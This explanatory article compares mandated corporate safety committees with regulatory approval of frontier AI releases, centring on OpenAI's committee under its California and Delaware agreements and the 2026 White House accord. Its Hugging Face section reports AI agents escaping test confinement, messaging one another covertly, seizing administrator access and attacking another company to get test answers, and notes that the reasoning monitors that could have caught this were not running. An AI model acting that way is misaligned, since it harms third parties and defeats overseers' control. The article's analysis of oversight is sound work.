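# Mandated internal safety committees versus external regulatory approval of frontier AI models

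## Who can decide whether a frontier model is released

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies train them and, for the most part, decide when to release them. Lawmakers who want a check on that decision have two main options, which they can combine. They can require each developer to keep an independent safety committee, usually a committee of its board of directors, with power to delay or stop a release. They can also require developers to get a public regulator's permission before releasing a model.

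Both mandated internal committees and external regulatory approval have to connect powers that are now separate. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Developers build models and decide whether to release them, while outside evaluators can examine models and warn of problems but mostly cannot stop a release.

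### What counts as a frontier model, and as a release

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. A statute needs something easier to measure, usually the computing power used in training. The 2023 US executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The main advantage of this measure is that a developer knows the figure before training starts. But according to Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, a fixed threshold goes out of date because better algorithms keep lowering the computing power a dangerous capability requires.

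A developer can release a model in several ways. It may offer the model through a website or a programming interface, which lets it watch for misuse and cut off access later. It may start with a small group of trusted users. Or it may publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, even if the developer is ordered to withdraw the model.

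Rules about public release do not cover a company's internal use of its models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public one, and these versions may have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs. Under one 2025 federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, enforcement applied only once a developer released a system externally.

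A rule that begins at release does not cover harm that arises during training and testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fist and colleagues had wanted licensing to cover development as well as deployment, partly because "deployment" has no clear boundary and partly because models can leak or be stolen.

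### The possible deciders

Four kinds of people or bodies could hold the decision. The table gives their usual position; a statute can alter most of it.

| Decider | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can order | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | The board of directors | In principle, everything in the company | Training, testing, release, withdrawal | The board, and through it the owners |
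| Safety committee | The board, sometimes under legal conditions | Reports from managers and auditors, plus whatever its charter lets it demand | Anything from advice to a delay or veto | The board and, under a mandate, the authority that enforces it |
| Independent verifier | Usually the developer, which pays it; a government may license it | Models, records and staff, as far as contract or law allows | Usually nothing; it reports | Its client, and any licensing authority |
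| Regulator | The government, under a statute | Whatever the law compels developers to disclose, and some classified intelligence | Refusal, conditions or suspension, as the statute provides | The legislature, the courts and the elected executive |

The safety committee varies most. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) studies a similar body, one that a company sets up to promote its own ethical behaviour. An internal board gets information easily, but it has little legal power, and management or the directors can disband it. An external board can bind the company by contract, though the company can still defy it and accept liability for breach. When the paper was written, the only such board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. At Axon, which makes tasers, the strongest action ethics board members could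 take was to resign, and nine of the eleven did so after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

A mandate could change much of this. A statute can forbid a company to dissolve its committee, guarantee the committee access to test results and make its veto legally binding, but it is harder to ensure by law that part-time directors are well informed.

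### Four forms of public control

Debates about regulation often conflate four distinct powers. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the public authority does nothing.

Under prior approval, a developer cannot release a model until the authority approves it. Delay therefore hurts the developer, who also has to supply the evidence for approval. Medicines are the familiar example, and *Certified Safe* (2024) makes the case for a similar regime for frontier AI.

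A licence is a permission that can carry conditions and that the authority can withdraw. It need not concern a particular release. Fist and colleagues proposed that developers show they meet safety standards to obtain a licence before any training run above a set amount of computing power. A developer whose licence covers its work in general can release several models without further approval, but licensing amounts to prior approval if each model needs its own licence before release.

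Under pre-release review without a veto, a public body examines the model, but the developer decides whether to release it and can do so even if the reviewers don't respond. The executive order of June 2026 takes this form. The Hoover Institution describes it as setting up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators, with an express provision that the order not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

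With stop orders, unlike prior approval, a developer can release a model and keep it available unless the authority finds a danger and acts. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) gives an example of how abrupt a stop order can be. On June 12, 2026, the US government used an export control directive to effectively suspend worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision. Sexton objects that the government already has something like a veto but no regular procedure for using it.

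### One release decision under three regimes

A hypothetical case shows why it matters who decides. A developer has a safety framework, a set of written rules for testing models and choosing safeguards based on the results. Under the framework, a model that can break into at least ten of twenty simulated company networks without human help can't be released until it has stronger safeguards. The new model breaks into nine, but one engineer thinks it would break into eleven or twelve if it had more time for each attempt. A rival plans to launch in three weeks, and the managers want to release the model.

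Under a committee-only regime, the committee first sees the score that managers send it, nine out of twenty, which is below the threshold. It can't tell from that score that the time limit was disputed. If the committee hears of the engineer's doubt, it can act fast, because the model, the logs and the people who ran the test are all in the company. It orders a longer test and has the result within days. If the new score is eleven, the committee can hold the release, though it knows that the rival's committee may read a similar result more generously. It could also decide that extra monitoring is enough and release the model. Either way, the company need not tell anyone outside that the model crossed the threshold, and nobody outside had a say in setting the threshold at ten. Employees may keep using the model throughout, unless the law gives the committee authority over internal use.

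If only a regulator decides, the developer files its results and waits. The regulator may know things the developer does not, such as intelligence agencies' findings about attacks that hostile groups are preparing. Fist and colleagues suggested that the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA advise on which cyber capabilities are dangerous. The same rule also restricts the rival, which eases some of the commercial pressure. But the filed result is still nine, and the regulator finds the problem with the time limit only if its staff think to ask, or have the skill and computing power to rerun the test, which could take weeks or months.

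If both are in place and work well, the committee orders the longer test and sends the regulator the new result and the engineer's objection. The regulator considers these alongside what it knows about current attacks and allows a first release only to the defenders of power grids and hospitals. The arrangement could also work badly. The committee might approve the model because the regulator will check it, while the regulator relies on the committee's approval. Schuett and colleagues raise a similar worry about ethics boards: other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. A law that gives both bodies a decision would have to specify whether the committee's refusal is final and ensure that its approval doesn't bind the regulator.

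### Three positions on mandated committees

The first view is that a committee is a weaker substitute for a regulator. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and they lost their seats when he returned. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive and used it, but could not make the decision last against staff and outside opposition. This evidence comes from one company with a voluntary arrangement. A mandated committee would have the law behind it, but legal power alone was not enough for OpenAI's board. A mandate would help to the extent that a public authority was prepared to defend the committee's decisions,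 and the more a committee depends on such backing, the stronger the case for giving the authority its own decision on release.

The second view is that the two designs complement each other. Schuett has developed this view most fully for AI. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) adapts a model that is common in banking. The managers who build and sell products form the first line and are responsible for the risks. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which helps and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, separate from management and reporting directly to the board. Outside auditors and public supervisors are outside the three lines.

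The third line exists because directors work part-time and depend on executives for their information. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Internal auditors could ask whether the people who built a model also graded its tests, or whether the company had really followed its safety framework. In the frameworks they published in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed to pause if safeguards fell short. Schuett points out that a pause is so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. In the invented case, an internal auditor is the person most likely to have told the committee about the time limit.

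Schuett thinks internal bodies are not enough, because senior management can capture the auditors and few people know both auditing and AI. He writes that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary. Such regulation may require internal audit, as regulation in other industries does. Fist and colleagues likewise recommended both internal audit and licensing in a single document.

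The evidence for this is thin. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed the three-lines model, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but the sample was small and the finding concerns only perceived risk. Internal audit also informs decisions rather than making them, so Schuett's argument supports giving a committee good information more than it supports giving it the final decision.

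The third position is that mandating a committee delegates a public judgment to a private body. *Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger, 2006) makes the general argument, which predates frontier AI. When a rule tells firms to manage a risk and lets them decide what that means, the firms exercise the kind of discretion that Congress gives to agencies. Agencies have to show that their decisions are rational, responsive to the law's purpose and open to review, but firms usually don't. Bamberger argues that well-meaning people in firms can reach arbitrary decisions without noticing, because the routines that make a firm efficient also filter out unfamiliar risks, especially where the public goal slows down the firm's main business.

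The argument is especially strong for frontier models because committees have no settled standard to apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harms. So a committee that draws the line at ten networks is choosing how much danger other people will bear. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) raises the issue of legitimacy in discussing the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Abiri argues that publishing such a document makes the company's choices transparent but gives the public no authority over them. Many specialists seem to share the concern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds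 for intolerable risk.

Delegation need not be a reason to abolish committees. Bamberger wanted to attach public duties to private discretion, and American finance has long done something similar. Lawfare describes self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA, which oversees brokers, as a way for the industry to govern itself through binding rules that the government can approve or change. The objection to delegation is strongest when a committee sets its own threshold, and weakens considerably if a public authority sets the threshold and the committee has to give reasons for its decisions.

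Which position is right depends partly on four disputed matters. The first is expertise. According to Tech Policy Press, most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the developers, but according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the skill. On speed, Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, concedes that frontier models appear on a timescale of months and that government agencies can take years. The third dispute is over who has to explain a mistaken approval and bear the consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person accountable for each decision because committees tend to diffuse responsibility. The last dispute is over capture, since an industry can influence its regulator's decisions, managers can influence a committee's, and a verifier may hesitate to fail the client that pays it.

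## OpenAI's safety committee under its agreements with two states

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest yet to a mandated committee with power over releases. It is a small group of directors who can hold a model back. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware have required OpenAI to keep the committee since October 2025. No AI statute imposed this requirement. The two states had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and needed them not to object when it reorganised its business. The agreements came eleven months before the September 2026 White House accord on board committees.

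### From advisory group to state condition

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024. Sam Altman led it with two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and its job was to make recommendations, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. Altman was therefore helping to review decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. In September 2024 the company made it an "independent Board oversight committee" with authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The AI researcher Zico Kolter now chairs it.

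At that point OpenAI could have abolished the committee at any time. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit, which then controlled the whole business, with no say over safety. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit would no longer control it and would give money to health care, education and science. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the change, describes the nonprofit's remaining influence as that of a minority shareholder.

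Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits her and her California colleague, Rob Bonta, with prompting OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 both agreed, on conditions, not to object to a revised plan.

The two attorneys general drew their authority from charity law. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, because the nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. This authority let them bind only OpenAI, since a rival that had never been a charity would not have needed their permission.

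### What the agreements require

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms most fully. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, rather than to the company, OpenAI Group. It oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" at both. A contract between the two must give the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does in this area. The committee can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. For example, if the limit were breaking into ten networks, the committee could still refuse to allow the release of a model that broke into nine.

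The chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given on safety and security. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

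To support this work, the company has to provide the staff, technology and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The company also has to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware's conditions on the committee, its chair and the second director are much the same.

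Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). But they made those powers harder for OpenAI to take away. The company must now notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

It is harder to tell how far the committee's powers reach. For the details, the memorandum refers to a non-public September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board and to the contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI must give to the attorney general but need not publish. Not For Private Gain criticized the committee's powers at the time as either under-defined or defined in documents that outsiders couldn't read. For example, an outsider can't tell whether the company needs the committee's approval to test a dangerous model with its safeguards switched off.

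### What each attorney general can do about a breach

If OpenAI breaks the California terms, Attorney General Bonta can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. He also kept all his other legal rights, and his decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. The California memorandum sets no fines and does not let him stop a release himself, so he would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises.

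Jennings's announcement does not mention a penalty either. Her main recourse is to sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. When the deal was made, she said her office was "not shy" about going to court.

Charity law may reach further than the agreements themselves, because both attorneys general can act against nonprofit directors who fail in their duties to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could therefore intervene, in principle, if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This would be the closest thing to a public appeal against a committee's decision, but it would be a poor substitute for prior approval. The case would probably come after the release, and a court might well find that the directors had met their duties of loyalty and care to the mission even if the model turned out to be unsafe.

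An attorney general can bring such a case only after learning that something is wrong. The California terms provide for meetings twice a year with members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee and every quarter with senior people from the company, but none with the safety committee. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review corporate changes such as a sale of control, not to examine a model. OpenAI has to keep the attorney general's office informed about its operations in general, but no term specifically requires it to report that the committee has delayed a release or that managers resisted.

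### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a suit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said that many other times it had delayed the model by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

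This sworn testimony shows that the committee has some influence. It also suggests that its informal power to delay a release matters more than its formal power to vote against one. A committee that can postpone its final review until it gets the data it wants can hold up a release that way, which is easier for part-time directors than confronting management.

But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what worried its members. It is also unclear whether the two requests came before or after the October 2025 agreements, so they are not evidence that state backing made any difference. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept. If nobody resisted, the committee has not yet faced the kind of revolt that OpenAI's board faced in November 2023.

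In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Smith (2026) in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*. Smith attributes the decision to the company, so it can't be counted as a third use of the committee's power.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI lost control of models while testing how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI intended the agents, copies of a model working through tasks on their own, to stay in closed test environments without internet access. They got out and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days to find answers to the test.

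About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. Around 700 of them joined the attack, which involved over 17,000 separate actions. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

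Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of August 26. The June 27 entry comes from Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents in a training run start leaving messages for one another | Nobody identified |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet despite the restrictions | One internal team, which also sees some of the messages |
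| June 27 | Suspicious activity continues | Responders, who link it to a test but advise that stopping the test is not required |
| July 4–5 | Agents overload an internal service and it fails | Security leaders, who are unaware of the message board |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access after repairs | Nobody identified |
| From July 10 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shuts the intrusion down |
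| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect the attack to its own tests | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

The committee has no known role in these events. On July 24 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any part before then, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. In its August account, OpenAI describes what teams and leaders did and promises clearer rules on who can stop a test or approve restarting it, but does not mention the committee.

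The committee's power to halt releases was of little use here, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. Its remit also covers development, so on paper it could have required better safeguards for tests. OpenAI already had one such safeguard, software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

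So a committee member who had asked in the spring which tests were running without monitoring might have prevented the attack. But only someone who knew in detail how the company tests its models would be likely to ask. A committee also can't count on warnings reaching it unprompted. What one team saw in late May had not made the danger clear to the leaders who dealt with the July 5 failure, and outside directors are even further from the teams' work. An internal auditor of the kind Schuett recommends would have had a better chance of connecting what the team saw in May with the July failure.

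### The inquiries

State officials responded faster than any procedure in the 2025 agreements would have required. In early August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena on September 30. On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sent legal demands for documents to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements.

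On November 16, California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation that oversees it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, as well as penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

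After the most serious failure so far, Bonta sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, relying on general business law rather than the 2025 agreement, which the state had negotiated to govern safety. He may have had practical reasons. The agreement sets no penalties, and to use it he would have had to show that OpenAI broke a particular term, when several of the terms rest on unpublished documents.

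The suit also shows that a state can compel a company to disclose information it has not made public. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The state still says that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The complaint describes the company's answers to the subpoenas as mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the detailed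 technical and independent reports published since the attack, and said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office.

### Part-time members and overlapping boards

In a September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's conduct against the agreements term by term. It rated the company compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. It found possible breaches of three other terms: the rule that directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety, the duty to give the Foundation adequate resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent.

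The committee's resources are a concern because it consists entirely of part-time directors and has no known staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those announced were for grantmaking and general operations. When a lawyer in the Musk trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain points out that this is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives a committee of the nonprofit the final say on safety.

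When the assessment appeared, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. By the coalition's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, a safety committee member who runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Directors on both boards are supposed to set profit aside on safety questions and consider it on other matters, even within the same meeting.

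Even a director who serves only the Foundation has a reason to favour growth. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth some $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The incentive is weaker than an ordinary investor's because no director personally receives the money, but the Foundation's charitable plans depend on it.

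OpenAI also does not publish the committee's decisions or the reasons for them, and has not explained what counts as a safety and security matter. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised its safety framework since April 2025, and the framework did not reflect the committee's power under the agreements to halt a release. Nor did it set out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, which were to be written before any model reached that level. Those safeguards were still unwritten when OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI promised in August to update the framework, and paused some work on Astra while it strengthened security. Until the update came, the committee had no written standard for judging models with critical capabilities.

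Much of this assessment infers a problem from a lack of public information. The committee may have staff that OpenAI has never announced, and the attorneys general may have learned more in their private meetings. The coalition also opposed the restructuring from the start. Still, OpenAI could settle several of these points by publishing a few documents, and the secrecy is itself a defect in an arrangement meant to protect the public.

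### What OpenAI has changed

The second director, Paul Christiano, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the Foundation's board and the company's, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's. With his appointment, two of eleven directors serve only the Foundation. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this meets the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

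Christiano's appointment probably matters more for the committee's expertise than for its formal independence. Few people know more than he does about how frontier models can go wrong, and the committee now has two members without a vote on the company's board. The appointment also means the government's own evaluators lose his help. He remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, but will take no part there in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluation.

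OpenAI's first annual report on the mission had not appeared when Not For Private Gain completed its assessment, and there was still no sign of it in early December 2026, more than a year after the agreement took effect. If OpenAI has not published the report, this is the clearest breach so far of a term that anyone can check. The coalition had asked for the report to cover the committee's staff, how the committee used its powers, and its role in the Hugging Face affair.

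Most of the other reforms concern the company's operations. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On November 16, the day California sued, the company announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If the assessors' findings reach the committee, they could provide some of the technical help it seems to lack.

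In October three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside experts as they used to. This is one side of a dispute. But a committee without its own investigators depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak, so it would hear less if they believed that speaking up was dangerous, even if they were mistaken.

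### Protecting members from removal

Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after voting to dismiss Altman. The California terms would not clearly prevent a similar removal. They name Kolter as committee chair at the time of the restructuring but don't specify his term or the grounds on which the board may replace him. OpenAI must warn California about changes to the committee's authority, but not about changes to its membership. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance, which might include the removal of a chair. The board that could replace Kolter includes Altman, and most of its members are directors of the company.

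A proposal published in Lawfare would protect safety committee members from removal, using independent agencies as a model. The laws that set up such agencies have traditionally allowed the president to dismiss their heads only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty, and not over a disagreement about policy. Under the same rule, OpenAI's board could remove a member for ceasing to attend meetings but not for delaying a profitable release.

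Allowing committee members to be removed only for cause would fix a real weakness with little disruption to the company's ordinary business. It would also make idle or timid members harder to replace, unless someone outside the company could remove them for failing to act. An attorney general or a court could decide what counts as cause, but the private committee would then again depend on public authority. Job security would not have solved the problem of July 2026. There is no evidence that anyone threatened the members then, and they may not have known about the problem.

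Secure tenure would also only partly solve the problem of 2023, because members could keep their seats through a similar revolt but employees could still leave the company.

### What a regulator would have seen

Whether an external regulator would have seen more than the committee depends on what it had the power to examine. A regulator that only approved releases would have seen no more, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model and so would have filed no application. The regulator would have learned of the attack when the public did, from Hugging Face's announcement on July 16.

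A regulator with authority over testing could have done better by requiring monitoring during any test of hacking ability and sending inspectors to check. The committee could apparently have imposed the same requirement. But inspectors do this work full time and can ask several developers the same questions, while the committee, as far as outsiders know, had a handful of directors with other jobs.

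Mandatory incident reporting would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing. The company's leaders were not alarmed by the late-May observations, so they probably would not have reported them. The service failure of July 5 was more obviously reportable. A regulator that received the report might have asked why the agents had overloaded the system, and whether the tests should resume before anyone knew the cause.

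A regulator would also have had sources that no company committee has. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with its tests. Hugging Face also told law enforcement. An agency that held both Hugging Face's account and a report of OpenAI's July 5 failure could have connected the two before July 20. It could also have compared incidents across developers, which could help show whether OpenAI's failure was just bad luck or part of a wider problem. Within weeks it emerged that models from Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though in those cases someone had mistakenly left the models without proper confinement. OpenAI's committee had no right to information about its rivals' incidents.

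Legal powers would not have guaranteed full disclosure. California had subpoenas and, by its own account, still learned little more than the number of incidents. A regulator whose permission was required for testing would have had more leverage than a state investigating afterwards, because OpenAI would have had to answer its questions before continuing to test.

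## The September 2026 White House accord on board committees

On September 29, 2026, eleven months after OpenAI accepted its agreements with California and Delaware, six companies promised to have board committees that oversee safety. President Donald Trump signed the document at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

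The accord is voluntary, so the committees it describes are not mandated, unlike OpenAI's. California can take OpenAI to court over its committee, but the six companies in the accord gave no one a similar right.

The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

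### The four layers

The accord's text is about a page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it, including the opening principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies then commit to four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | Who acts | What they must do | What the company can decide |
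|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams running the controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run and which results are acceptable |
| 2 | An internal team | Ensure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team is separate from the managers it checks |
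| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor can see |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Who sits on the committee, and whether it can stop a release |

The design is close to Schuett's three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added. But Schuett's internal auditors answer to the board, while a company could put the accord's internal team under the managers whose work it checks. The team has to get problems fixed as well as find them.

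The second and third layers both concern whether controls are "operating as intended", a narrower question than whether a model is safe enough to release. For the hypothetical developer whose limit was breaking into ten of twenty simulated networks, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the test as designed and correctly scored the model at nine. The auditor would not have to consider whether ten was a sensible limit or whether the test allowed enough time for each attempt. The committee could then get a clean report on a model that was more dangerous than its score suggested.

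The accord improves on OpenAI's agreements with the states in one respect. Its committee is supposed to receive reports from the people who run the controls, as well as from auditors. OpenAI's agreements entitle the committee's chair to the information that the company's directors get, which may not include what a single team noticed in late May.

The accord does not give the committee the power to halt a release. The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, and a determined committee might argue that this requires the power to hold a model back. Managers could reply that fixing a problem after release also meets the requirement.

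### What the companies can decide for themselves

The accord does not specify how many directors should sit on the committee, what they should know about AI, or from whom they must be independent. Independence matters most where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can in effect choose its directors. A director with no other ties to Meta would be independent in the usual corporate sense, but would still owe the seat to the person whose decisions the committee reviews.

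American law already has a stricter version of this design for company accounts. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred members of listed companies' audit committees from taking consulting fees from the company. The committee, not management, appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and it must give employees a way to report concerns anonymously. The act also created a public body to inspect the auditors. The accord has a similar structure but none of these protections. Managers can pick and pay the evaluator themselves, which gives an evaluator who wants to be rehired a reason not to disappoint them.

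None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditors' findings or the committee's decisions, so a company could ignore the accord for some time before outsiders noticed.

The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other, since "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Developers have some reason to care about their rivals' safety, because a disaster at one would probably lead to regulation of them all. But the accord does not entitle them to see each other's audit reports. They only agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

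A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised independent audits but had none would risk enforcement. But the accord's terms are so loose that a company could meet them while doing very little.

### The arguments over self-policing

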